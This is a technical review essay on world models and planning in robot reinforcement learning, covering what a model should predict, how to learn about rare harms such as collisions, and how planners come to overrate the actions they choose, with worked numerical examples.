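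The planner had advantages that a robot would lack. It was given the true reward, looked up exact values in a table, and used only the relevant numbers, so errors in the other numbers could not affect it. A robot's critic uses a latent state that may mix relevant and irrelevant details, so an error about a shadow could change the predicted value. The strong correlation also depends on the artificial models. Among the seven trained networks, both kinds of error had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so contrary to expectation, larger errors went with more success, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

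Someone also has to know which numbers are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data by training a value function and measuring how much its output changed when they altered each number. The estimate put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting error measure predicted success no better than total error did. Adding the colour, which is irrelevant, to the correct list weakened the correlation among the artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45. Value-only training also has this problem, because a network that learns from rare rewards has to discover what matters from the same limited evidence.

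### A new task and a rare event

Wang and colleagues then changed the task but kept the world the same. The new task had two possible goals, and the colour determined which one was real. Entering the other ended the run with a reward of −1.

They compared a model that was unreliable about the colour with one that was unreliable about the switching bit. Both had succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the new task, the model with faulty colour predictions succeeded 82% of the time, with 35 of its 240 runs ending in the hazard, while the other still succeeded 97% of the time. The first model did worse despite having the lower total error (0.310 against 0.333). The new task broke a tie between the models, although the team calls the result a reversal of the ranking.

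This favours predicting more than value. Training a model only on value in the original task would not have required it to represent the colour. The puddles raise the same problem, because they had never affected a robot's rewards.

A network can also have a low average error and still fail to predict a rare event that the task depends on. One network learned from 12,000 random steps, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. Its average error was small for every number it predicted, and its total error matched that of artificial models that succeeded 97% of the time. But when the agent did reach the key, the network predicted a value of only 0.19 for having it, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The planner therefore could not reach the goal in its simulations, and it never succeeded.

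Relevant error was not a reliable measure of this kind of problem either. A network trained to predict only the six relevant numbers had the lowest relevant error of the seven networks, 0.011, but succeeded only 4% of the time. During imagined rollouts, its predictions drifted into states unlike those in its training data. The most successful network was trained with extra weight on the moments when the agent picked up the key or opened the door. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary training, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

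### Whether learning rewards disturbs other predictions

If broad prediction is useful for new tasks, designers need to know whether training a model to predict reward makes its other predictions worse. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* tests this directly in a reproduction of Dreamer 4. After training the video model on 200 simulated control tasks, the researchers trained two copies for another 30,000 steps, one without rewards and one with a reward head whose gradients changed the weights of the dynamics network.

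| Measure | Without reward | With reward | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of reconstructed images (decibels) | 35.67 | 35.68 | higher |
| Improvement over repeating the last frame (decibels) | 3.01 | 3.14 | higher |
| Error with shuffled actions ÷ error with correct ones | 1.67 | 1.62 | higher |
| Change when a prediction is decoded and re-encoded | 1.306 | 1.318 | lower |
| Instability while removing noise | 0.304 | 0.286 | lower |
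| Variation between repeated predictions | 0.515 | 0.510 | lower |

The third row measures how much the model's predictions depend on the actions. The last three rows are warning signs of hallucination, meaning predictions that look plausible but do not match what would happen. The team adjusted these three for the amount of movement in the scene.

None of the differences is significant. The reconstruction score could hardly have changed, because the encoder and decoder were fixed. The gain of 0.13 decibels in the second row corresponds to about 3% less squared error. So learning about reward did not damage the video predictions or clearly improve them. But the comparison did not include planning and covered a short period at the end of training, so it cannot show whether the reward gradients made the latent states more useful for choosing actions.

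### An experiment that could settle the question

VPFlow and the gridworld suggest that a planner can do well on a fixed task with poor predictions of many sensor readings. They do not show that training should leave those readings out, and the gridworld results after the task changed are a reason to keep them. The reward-gradient experiment did not test planning, but it suggests that a model that predicts video can also learn about reward without losing accuracy elsewhere. Learning to predict the next state can also help a policy directly, as it did for Cosmos Policy on kitchen tasks. For a robot whose penalties may change, the safest choice on current evidence is a broad model with a critic trained on the model's own predictions.

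A decisive experiment would change the task after training but keep the planner the same. Researchers would train three models of equal size on the same recordings: one to predict value, one to predict sensor readings, and one to predict both. Each would have a critic trained on imagined states. They would then freeze the models, change the rewards, and retrain only each model's reward head and critic, using the same small set of newly labelled recordings. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) points out that a purely latent model needs a new reward predictor for a new task even when the dynamics are unchanged, so some retraining is unavoidable.

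The new rewards should include a penalty for something that had never affected reward or movement, such as driving through a shallow puddle. If the value-trained model learned to avoid puddles as quickly as the other models, there would be little reason to predict the rest of the scene. If it did well on the original task but kept driving through puddles, the case for broad prediction would be much stronger. If the sensor-predicting model did worse even on the original task, Hu and Xu's claim would no longer depend on how the critics had learned.

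*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) trained MuZero agents on sets of robot-arm tasks, with and without learning to reconstruct images, and tested them on new tasks. Reconstruction did not help and may have made the results worse, although learning to predict more than reward and value did help agents on new levels of a familiar game. The robot-arm result is evidence against broad prediction, but the case for broad prediction now rests on large video models developed since then.

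*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) changes the rewards more cleanly, training the methods that use rewards on 32 reward formulas and testing all methods on 16 new ones. The methods only have to identify which first action would be best if the agent then acted at random, so the test does not measure whether an agent could complete a new task or avoid a new harm.

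## Learning about harm that is rare

A broad world model can represent everything a penalty depends on and still fail to predict the harm, because its training data contain so few examples of it. If one step in 1,000 ends in a collision, a model that never predicts one is right on 99.9% of steps. A training batch of 1,000 random steps contains one collision on average, and about 37% of such batches contain none.

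A model that predicts the right average collision rate can still be useless to a planner. Suppose a model predicts a collision probability of 0.001 everywhere, which matches the overall rate. At the blind corner, where the true probability is 0.2, it gives the short route a value of 6 − 28 × 0.001 = 5.97 instead of 0.4, so the robot takes that route. The robot needs to know where the rare collisions happen, and a low average error is little evidence that the model can predict this. The gridworld network whose training data rarely included the agent picking up a key had the same problem.

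Some researchers expect a shared model to learn to predict rare harm the same way it learns everything else, given suitable data. Others give harm a separate predictor or a separate memory, or treat it separately when the agent makes decisions.

### World models that expect success

Recordings of skilled behaviour make the imbalance worse. Drivers usually brake in time, so in driving data, dangerous situations almost always end harmlessly. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, dashcam footage from just before real accidents. The models often generated a future with no collision.

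The team then trained its own video model, taking about half of the training samples from a dataset of accident videos and giving extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. Starting from half a second before impact, this model generated a collision in 86% of accident scenes. It also generated a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same dataset.

That false-alarm rate is high for an event this rare. If one driving situation in 1,000 led to a crash, the model would produce about 93 false alarms for every correct alarm. False alarms that affect all candidate actions equally are tolerable in a planner, but false alarms would not be tolerable in an emergency brake.

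Models of robot arms have a similar bias. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, the real robot fails to lift a milk carton, while the model generates a successful lift from the same actions.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in Cosmos Policy without changing its architecture or training objective. They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then ran each altered sequence in a simulator to see whether it failed, and trained the network on both the failures and the successes.

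On one set of tasks, a version with extra training on the ordinary data gave 80% of failing sequences a value above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is success. Four networks trained with the altered sequences did this for between 30% and 43% of failing sequences. The network with the lowest figure gave a random success a higher value than a random failure 74% of the time, up from 50%, the level of chance. But it also wrongly valued 38% of successful sequences as failures, up from 31%.

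A model can make fewer optimistic errors without learning to recognise failure, simply by giving low values to almost everything. On another set of tasks, the same network gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99.4% of successes.

The kind of failure in the data mattered as well as the number. With the number of failures matched, Xu and colleagues found an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures when the failures were altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 when they were fresh failures from the robot's own policy. An altered demonstration shows what one action led to, as an ordinary failure does, but also that a different action from the same starting point would have succeeded. A planner has to make the same comparison when it chooses between actions.

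### Which errors experience corrects

An agent that learns from its own actions will sooner or later correct a false prediction that a route is safe, because it takes the route and crashes. But if it wrongly predicts harm, it stays away and never collects the evidence that would correct the prediction. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They used it to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk and novelty when they are only repeating what has worked.

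Suppose the true collision probability at the blind corner is 0.1, so that the short route is worth 3.2 and the long one 2. The robot starts with the short route, estimates the probability from its own record, and switches to the long route if the estimate rises above 1/7. About 47% of such robots (1 − 0.9⁶) would have a collision in their first six trips, which is enough to make them abandon the better route and lose 1.2 on every later run. If the true probability were 0.2, every robot that kept using the short route would eventually have enough collisions to switch. Schmidhuber's deadlock between controller and model is a related failure, in which the agent repeats a harmful action instead of a safe one.

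Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad first impression only makes the agent try an option fewer times, rather than avoid it completely. In his example, an option's reward averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14, because the first two trials make up two-thirds of the total after a bad start but only one-sixth after a good one.

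Slower learning reduces the bias but delays the response to a real increase in risk. Suppose a critic correctly values the short route at 3.2 and then receives a return of −22 from a collision. With a step size of 0.1, the value falls to 0.68 and the robot switches routes. With a step size of 0.01, it falls only to 2.95 and the robot stays on the short route. But if the collision probability had really risen to 0.2, the slower critic would need roughly 56 runs, with about 11 collisions, to bring the value below 2. Denrell and March describe the general trade-off, in which protecting a learner against rejecting good options makes it more likely to persist with bad ones.

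Giving crashes extra weight helps a robot that underestimates danger, but it makes an overcautious robot avoid even more. An overcautious robot can correct its predictions by learning from others. If it avoids a corner, recordings from another robot that passed the corner safely could correct its prediction without it having to risk a crash.

### Spreading a reward over neighbouring steps

Early evidence that rare rewards are a problem for a shared model came from Dreamer 3. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) plotted its reward predictions in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that gives a reward of 1 the first time a player completes each of 22 achievements. The model failed to predict most of these rewards. It also missed large rewards in simulated tasks with a robot arm, a robot hand and a wheel loader.

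Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about timing is one cause. Suppose the model's inputs show that a reward of 1 will come at one of three neighbouring steps, but not which. If the model predicts 1 at a single step and that step is wrong, its squared error is 2, with 1 for the false prediction and 1 for the missed reward. The step will be wrong two times in three, so the average error is 1.33. Predicting 0 at all three steps gives an error of only 1.

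The argument does not fully explain the missing rewards, because predicting 1/3 at all three steps gives an even lower error of 0.67. A planner that added up these predictions would get the right total. Something else must push the model towards predicting 0, and the small number of examples is a likely cause.

Their remedy is to spread each reward over neighbouring steps before training:

r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, with Σᵢ fᵢ = 1,

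where r̃ₜ is the new reward at step t and the weights fᵢ set how much of each neighbouring reward it includes. Spread evenly over nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. The total stays the same, a prediction that is a step early or late costs little, and the model has nine nonzero examples instead of one. A penalty of 20 for a collision would become about 2.2 at each of nine steps, some of them before the impact.

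Predictions improved for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents reached, but part of the improvement may come from an easier test. A prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half the target, and smoothing lowers the target. The team's bell-shaped smoothing reduces an isolated reward of 1 to a peak of about 0.13, so the threshold fell from 0.5 to about 0.07.

The task scores do not have that weakness. Smoothing clearly raised them in the robot-arm, robot-hand and wheel-loader tasks, though each method had only three training runs. It made little difference on standard tasks where rewards were already easy to predict. In Crafter, the bell-shaped and even versions lowered the score despite better predictions, probably because the model began to predict rewards that never came. A follow-up test of three even versions supports this explanation. Scores were highest when rewards were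 spread only to later steps and lowest when they were spread only to earlier steps.

That result is a reason for caution about pain signals, because a prediction of harm is useful only if it comes before the harm. Training the robot to predict harm at the positions leading up to a collision gives it earlier warning, but it also makes the robot predict harm at positions from which most trips end safely.

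Lee and colleagues also tested whether imbalance alone caused the problem. In the robot-arm task, they made sure that half of the training sequences contained a rare reward. The agent learned faster than the original Dreamer 3 but more slowly than with smoothing. Enlarging the reward head made almost no difference. A shared model can therefore learn rare rewards better from the same experience, but showing it the rare examples more often solves only part of the problem.

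### Later ways to handle rare rewards

Even a perfect reward model may not help a planner if rewards are rare. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, point out that when the goal is too far away to reach within the planner's horizon, every candidate has a predicted reward of 0. The critic should separate the candidates, but it also learns slowly from rare rewards. They therefore train the reward model on

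r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is a scaled copy of the critic's value. With γ = 1, a step from a position worth 0.4 to one worth 0.5 earns an extra 0.1, so the model has something to predict at every step. As long as Φ stays fixed, the extra term does not change which policy is best. In simulated robot-arm tasks, this method did better than reward smoothing.

Li and colleagues also train the critic to lean towards the higher returns it has seen, so that rare successes aren't lost in the average. This would be dangerous for rare harm because the critic could treat the blind corner as almost safe, as it could with the similar weighting that Destrade and colleagues used. For harm, the critic would have to lean towards the lower returns, which would bring back excessive caution.

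Other methods change how much each example counts. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) groups game episodes by their total reward and weights each group by one over the square root of its frequency. A group that makes up 1% of the data then supplies about 9% of the total weight. The rare episodes were wins at first and losses once the agent improved.

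*DreamerV3-XP* (2025) chooses which recordings to replay based on their return, image error and value error, and reports faster learning, especially when rewards are rare. *WMPO* (2025) uses a classifier, rather than the world model, to judge whether an imagined attempt succeeded. It trains the classifier on equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful clips.

### Intrinsic fear and forgotten catastrophes

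As an agent gets better at avoiding harm, harm becomes rarer in its data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that the agent can then forget why it was avoiding something. They studied DQN, which learns values from a store of recent experience. Once harmful experiences drop out of the store, training no longer keeps the values of states near the danger low. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because harmful experiences become an ever smaller share of the store.

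Adventure Seeker is a simple game that was built to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and the reward at each step equals the position. Each move changes the position by 0.01 plus some random noise, and the player falls off by going past either end. A good policy climbs until it nears the top and then steps back. DQN quickly learned to do this, but with further training it switched to moving uphill at every position and fell off again.

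The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. It works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the program puts the states within the fear radius before it into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that run into a safe buffer.
2. It trains the second network on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers. The danger buffer keeps its examples, so they remain half of the training data however rare catastrophes become.
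3. It subtracts the predicted danger from DQN's learning target.

Leaving out the discount factor, the new target is

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here Q(s′, a′) is the predicted value of an action in the next state, F(s′) is the predicted danger there, and the fear factor λ sets how much that danger counts. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

Training on equal numbers of danger and safe states exaggerates the danger. Suppose the two-route robot always takes the short route, with p = 0.2 and a fear radius of 1. Every state in the danger buffer is then the position just before the corner. If runs without a collision add all four positions to the safe buffer, the position before the corner makes up about 24% of that buffer. The network learns a danger of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.24), or about 0.81, although the true probability is 0.2. Designers can adjust λ to allow for this, but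 they cannot read F as the chance of a crash.

Because the penalty changes the agent's objective, Lipton and colleagues worked out how much reward it could cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then

average reward lost ≤ λε.

For the Atari agents, which used λ = 0.5, spending 1% of the time in danger gives a loss of at most 0.005 per step. The Adventure Seeker experiment used λ = 40, which raises that limit to 0.4, and if more than 2.5% of the time is spent in danger, the bound allows the agent to lose all its reward. The guarantee is therefore weak for a robot that works close to danger. If the collision probability at the corner were 0.1, the best policy would pass that corner on every run and spend about a quarter of its steps in the danger state.

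In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. The method also greatly improved on DQN in pole balancing, but it needed a long enough fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly, because their fear network warned them only five moves before a fall, too late to recover. The team therefore used a radius of 20.

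The Atari results were more mixed. Treating each lost life as a catastrophe raised the score in all three games tested. In Asteroids the agent also lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest it lost them about as often as before. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, plain DQN scored nothing in the available time, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. These gains show that the added penalty can speed up learning, but only the toy tasks clearly show that it prevents forgetting.

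Replaying catastrophes to DQN more often, without a fear network, did not help in the toy tasks. This is some of the best evidence for treating rare harm specially, because it suggests that more frequent examples are not enough. But the fear network is also trained on labels for the states before each catastrophe, which replay does not add. The fear radius sets how many of these states are labelled, so it turns one rare event into several training examples, much as reward smoothing does. A shared network trained on the same labels might do as well as a separate fear network, but the experiment did not test one.

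The danger buffer also preserves outdated predictions of harm. If someone puts up a mirror at the blind corner, the old crashes still make up half of the training data, and a robot that avoids the corner adds no safe trips to balance them.

### Pain as a ceiling

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies an agent with one body that it cannot replace. The agent does not know how fast its body wears and can find out only by wearing it further. Its network weights stay fixed throughout its life, so it can only record the pain signal from each activity and use those records to choose its work.

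The main simulation follows floor layers from age 16 to 65. Each year, the program divides the worker's time among eight kinds of work, choosing the shares aⱼ that give

the largest Σ aⱼŷⱼ, subject to Σ aⱼĉⱼ ≤ 0.38,

where ŷⱼ is the expected output of job j and ĉⱼ is its remembered pain reading. Pain therefore acts as a ceiling, like the cost limit in SafeDreamer, and the program never subtracts it from these workers' output. The worker gets a reading for a job only by doing it, and an untried job counts as painless.

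Suppose kneeling work has the highest output and a reading of 0.5. The ceiling then allows kneeling for at most 76% of the year, and the rest goes to the most productive job with no reading, however damaging that job is. A worker that remembers older readings rules out harmful jobs one at a time until it finds a gentle one. A worker that remembers only the latest readings loses the reading for kneeling soon after it stops kneeling, and then goes back to it. Workers with only the latest readings did this 6.6 times in an average career, and workers that remembered older ones never did.

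Maass ran each policy in the same 2,000 simulated bodies. The table also includes a simulated care robot that lifts patients until it loses its certification.

| Agent | Floor layer's working life ends at age | Floor layer's career output | Care robot's service in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain signal | 55.2 | 33.7 | 51.5 |
| Pain signal without memory | 56.2 | 34.3 | 323.3 |
| Pain signal with memory | 59.6 | 36.1 | 289.2 |
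| No pain signal, gentle work from the start | 61.5 | 34.4 | 167.5 |

For the floor layers, the signal and memory together added 4.4 working years, and memory accounted for 3.4 to 3.9 of them. About 69% of the bodies gained working years and none lost any, although 23% had lower career output. Memory shortened the care robot's working life by 34 months. The robot can calculate the strain of every activity from its motor signals, even for activities it has never tried. It therefore does not need memory to find gentle work, and memory only made it too cautious.

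The results depend on several assumptions:

- Wear is gradual and permanent, so a job that was harmful once remains harmful. Memory would be less useful if dangers came and went.
- The variation in how fast bodies wear is Maass's choice. Over the range he tried, the gain was between 3.1 and 5.6 years.
- The output of each job is also his own estimate.
- The worker does not know in advance which jobs are gentle. With that knowledge, a worker with no pain signal lasted until 61.5.
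- Nobody limits how much a worker kneels. When a work rule capped kneeling for everyone, the signal and memory shortened working life by about a year on average, and 44% of bodies lost years.

The fourth assumption matters most for robots, because a manufacturer can collect wear data from many machines and build what it learns into each new one. When Maass trained policies on a whole population of floor layers, adding the pain signal and memory gained only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output.

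Another of his simulations is closer to the case of rare harm. Each machine in a fleet has a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous for it, and the third incident destroys the machine. Trained policies with both the signal and memory lost 15% of the machines, compared with 53% without memory and 55% without the signal. A simple hand-written rule that avoided a kind of work after one incident lost none.

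Training worked much less well when only about one machine in eleven had a defect. Policies with the signal and memory lost 61% of the defective machines, compared with 76% for policies with neither. With the usual amount of random exploration during training, the signal and memory made almost no difference. The policies had the same signal and memory as before, but too few examples to learn to use them. This supports building in the response to harm when the harm is very rare, at least if the agent gives up little by avoiding it.

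### An experiment on equal terms

These studies support treating rare harm specially but do not establish that it needs a separate predictor. The driving model and the repaired Cosmos Policy learned to predict more failures with a shared network and better data. Intrinsic fear used a separate network, but Lipton and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no world model. Maass stored pain readings in a simple record and did not test a learned predictor of harm.

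A fair test would train four agents of equal size on the same recordings. The first would have an ordinary shared reward head. The second would have the same head but train on balanced data, with danger labels that spread each collision over the steps before it. The third would add a separate harm output to the shared latent state, and the fourth would use a separate harm network. Both would train on the same balanced data and danger labels as the second. Researchers would repeat the test with collisions on one step in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

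The experimenters would score each agent's predictions on pairs of action sequences that start from the same state, one ending in a collision and one not. They would report missed collisions and false alarms separately. They would then let each agent practise until collisions had almost disappeared from its recent data, and repeat the test to measure forgetting. Finally, they would make one of the hazards safe and count how many runs each agent needed before it used the route past that hazard again.

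If the second agent matched the last two at every collision rate, learning about harm would require special data but not a separate predictor. If it fell behind only as collisions became rarer, the results would show how rare a harm must be to justify a separate predictor. An agent that never forgot a crash but also never returned to the safe route would be overestimating harm instead of underestimating it.

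## What goes wrong when the planner picks the highest predicted value

A critic's predictions can be right on average and still be too high for the action a planner chooses. An action may have the highest predicted value because it is good or because the critic overestimates its value. The more actions the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose value the critic badly overestimates. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse.

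### The size of the selection effect

Suppose a planner compares N actions that all have the same true value v. The critic predicts v + eᵢ for action i, where the errors eᵢ are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the action with the largest error, so the critic overrates the chosen action by these average amounts:

| Actions compared | Average overrating of the chosen action |
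|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

A short derivation shows why the growth is slow. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponentials for all N errors. For a normal error, this exponential averages exp(t²σ²/2). Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials,

exp(t × E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t × max e)] ≤ N × exp(t²σ²/2).

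Taking logarithms gives E[max e] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

E[max e] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

For 1,000 candidate actions, this limit is 3.72σ, a little above the exact average. N appears only inside a logarithm, so the size of the errors matters more than the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, halving the errors reduces the overrating as much as cutting the number of candidates to 12.

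If all the actions are equally good, the robot does no worse by choosing an overrated one, but it gets less than the critic predicted. With 100 routes worth 2 each and σ = 2, the chosen route's predicted return is about 7 and its actual return is 2.

When the actions differ in value, prediction errors can make the planner pick a worse one. In the two-route example, the long route is worth 2 and the short one 0.4. With σ = 1, the short route has the higher prediction 12.9% of the time, which reduces the value the robot gets by an average of 0.21 per run. The critic's prediction for the chosen route is too high by 0.30 on average.

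*SAFER* (2026), which proposes a planner for self-driving cars, states the general rule that if the critic is right on average about every candidate, it overrates the chosen one, on average, by at least the average loss from choosing wrongly. The highest prediction is never below the prediction for the best route, which averages 2 here, but the chosen route is worth only 1.79 on average.

Uneven errors are worse because they make the planner favour unfamiliar actions. Suppose ten familiar routes are worth 2 each, with a prediction error of 0.1, and ten unfamiliar routes are worth −2 each, with a prediction error of 3. The highest prediction among the unfamiliar routes averages 2.6, compared with about 2.15 among the familiar ones. The planner picks an unfamiliar route about 58% of the time, and each time it gets 4 less than a familiar route would have given.

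Similar actions usually have similar errors. This weakens the effect, because an error that all the candidates share doesn't change their ranking. If the errors of each pair of actions have a correlation of 0.75, the overrating is half the amount in the table.

### Errors in the critic and errors in the dynamics

Temporal-difference learning can feed the overrating back into the critic. The training target for one step includes the critic's prediction for the next action, and the policy network picks that action because the critic rates it highly. Suppose this selection adds b to the next value, on average, and the critic's predictions are already too high by B. The target is then too high by γ(B + b). With repeated training, the error settles where B = γ(B + b), so

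B = γb ÷ (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an overrating of 0.1 per step grows to 9.9 in the worst case, where every state is overrated equally and experience never corrects the error. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies the same bias in language models and credits Thrun and Schwartz with first identifying it in 1993. In 2021, Dalal and colleagues showed that searching deeper with learned values can make an agent's decisions worse.

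Errors in the dynamics network build up along a plan instead. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, give a bound on the return that an agent planning H steps ahead can lose in the long run:

loss ≤ 2 ÷ (1 − γᴴ) × [c(H)ε_m + ε_p/2 + γᴴ(1 + γ²) ÷ (1 − γ)² × ε_v]

Here ε_m is the dynamics network's largest error, ε_v is the critic's largest error, and ε_p is the loss from an imperfect search. As the plan gets longer, c(H) grows and γᴴ shrinks, so a longer plan depends more on the dynamics and less on the critic. At γ = 0.99, 97% of the critic's error enters the score of a three-step plan, compared with 74% for a thirty-step plan.

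An error in the dynamics network can also make a plan's predicted value wrong, even if the critic is perfect. If the network predicts that the robot will get round the blind corner when it would hit the wall, the critic correctly assigns a value of 8 to a position the robot won't reach.

### When a larger search helps

A planner can also fail because it never tries the right action, so the selection effect does not mean that it should always search less. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a perfect model and a perfect critic. At each step, one of ten actions leads onward and the other nine end any chance of reward. A search over 1,000 random sequences finds the right three-step sequence 63% of the time, but its chance of finding the right ten-step sequence is about one in ten million.

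*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these failures using tasks with a known solution. It scores that solution with the planner's own cost, the distance between the predicted outcome and a goal image. If the known solution has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, the search missed a better-scoring plan. Otherwise, the cost ranks a plan that fails above one that works.

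In PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the search had missed a better plan in 29 of 34 failures with one world model. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the cost function favoured a failing plan in all 67 failures with the same kind of model. The problem was the predicted outcomes, not the cost function. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost function to real outcomes, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. On predicted outcomes, it did so only 54% of the time, close to chance.

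Making the search four times larger raised success in PushT from 62 to 70 of 96 tasks. In Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 68 to 70 in PushT and from 27 to 34 in Metaworld, though the Metaworld gain could be due to chance. With both models, lower predicted costs in Metaworld were almost unrelated to better real outcomes.

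*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) also found that a wider search helps in PushT, raising the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% with the same scoring rule. After the wide search, a random candidate from the final group succeeded about as often as the one with the best score, evidently because the search had moved the whole group towards good plans.

A planner's success can depend more on the quality of its model than on the task. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks the same and reduced the numerical precision of the model that predicts outcomes. With one model at full precision, a search that started from recorded demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new tasks. It solved 44 at 5 bits of precision and 6 at 4 bits.

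Sometimes the candidates are so similar that choosing between them can neither help nor hurt much. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested Cosmos Policy on simulated kitchen tasks. In 82% of the situations, all the candidates led to the same result. Choosing by learned value lowered the success rate by 1.66 percentage points compared with a random choice, and a perfect choice would have raised it by only 1.40 points.

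### Overestimation and underestimation in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, so its scores depend heavily on its critic. Lin and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with the average return over 100 runs in which the policy network acted without the planner. The predictions were too high in all four tasks and stayed too high as training went on.

| Task | Number of motor commands | Overestimation |
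|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid on slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

These tasks differ in more than the number of motor commands. The percentages can also be large because the policy network earned very little reward, so any error is large by comparison.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the recordings contain the planner's behaviour. But the critic's training target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), uses the action the policy network would choose next. If the recordings contain nothing like that action, training on them cannot correct the critic's error about it. An agent that followed its policy network would eventually take the overrated action and get a lower return than the critic predicted.

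Wang and colleagues, who built Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control (BMPC) on TD-MPC2, compared the policy network with the planner. The two performed about equally well on a simple walking robot task, but the network fell far behind when a simulated humanoid or dog had to run. The critic values the end of each plan as if the network would take over from there. When the network is weaker than the planner, even a perfectly trained critic would underestimate the reward the robot goes on to receive, because the planner keeps choosing the actions.

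*Dream-MPC* reports that TD-MPC2's critic overestimated values for the running dog early in training and underestimated them by the end. The critic also gave values that were too low when it scored the actions of BMPC's stronger policy, because it had not learned enough about good running. A critic from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner had the same problem and did worse, giving nearly the same low value to every run.

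Part of the disagreement is about which return to compare with the prediction. *DPMPC* (2026) splits the critic's error into two parts. If V̂ is the prediction, then

V̂ − V(planner) = [V̂ − V(policy network)] + [V(policy network) − V(planner)].

The first part is the critic's error about the policy network. The second part is negative whenever the planner performs better than the network. Suppose the network's return is 50, the planner's is 100, and the critic predicts 80. The critic then overestimates the network's return by 60% and underestimates the planner's by 20%.

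This does not explain every result, because Chang and colleagues compared critics' predictions with the planner's own return and still found overestimation. They had a planner choose actions for MR.Q, an agent with networks much like TD-MPC2's but normally no planner. The critic then overestimated in nearly every task, and performance fell in 16 of 17. The same planner improved TD-MPC2 in 12 of the 17 tasks, although the two agents' dynamics networks were about equally accurate.

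TD-MPC2 overestimated less than MR.Q did with a planner, but its errors were still large in the tasks where the planner made it perform worse. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on the task, the stage of training and the rest of the agent, as well as on the comparison.

A critic that underestimates on average can still overestimate the action the planner picks. If its errors have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated of 100 equally good actions is overestimated by 1.51 on average (−1 + 2.51). Testing the critic only on ordinary behaviour would not reveal this.

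### Imagined grasps

Errors in a dynamics network can produce imagined successes that are easy to recognise. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) presents RP1, a neural network trained to plan for simulated robots. RP1 starts with a sequence of actions and revises it several times, using the predicted value of the outcome and its gradient. It needs 9 imagined rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for a standard search.

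In a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, the gripper sometimes missed. LeWorldModel, one of the two world models RP1 used, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. RP1 was vulnerable to this error despite using few rollouts, because its training had already compared a vast number of imagined plans and reinforced those with the best predicted outcomes, whether or not the predictions were true.

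Sommer and Schilling let the trained planner act, then added recordings of its attempts, including failures, to the world model's training data. They then retrained the planner on the corrected model. One round raised the success rate from 92.7% to 95.0%. Doing nothing already succeeded 56% of the time, so they also calculated the share of the remaining 44 points that the planner gained, which rose from 83.4% to 88.6%.

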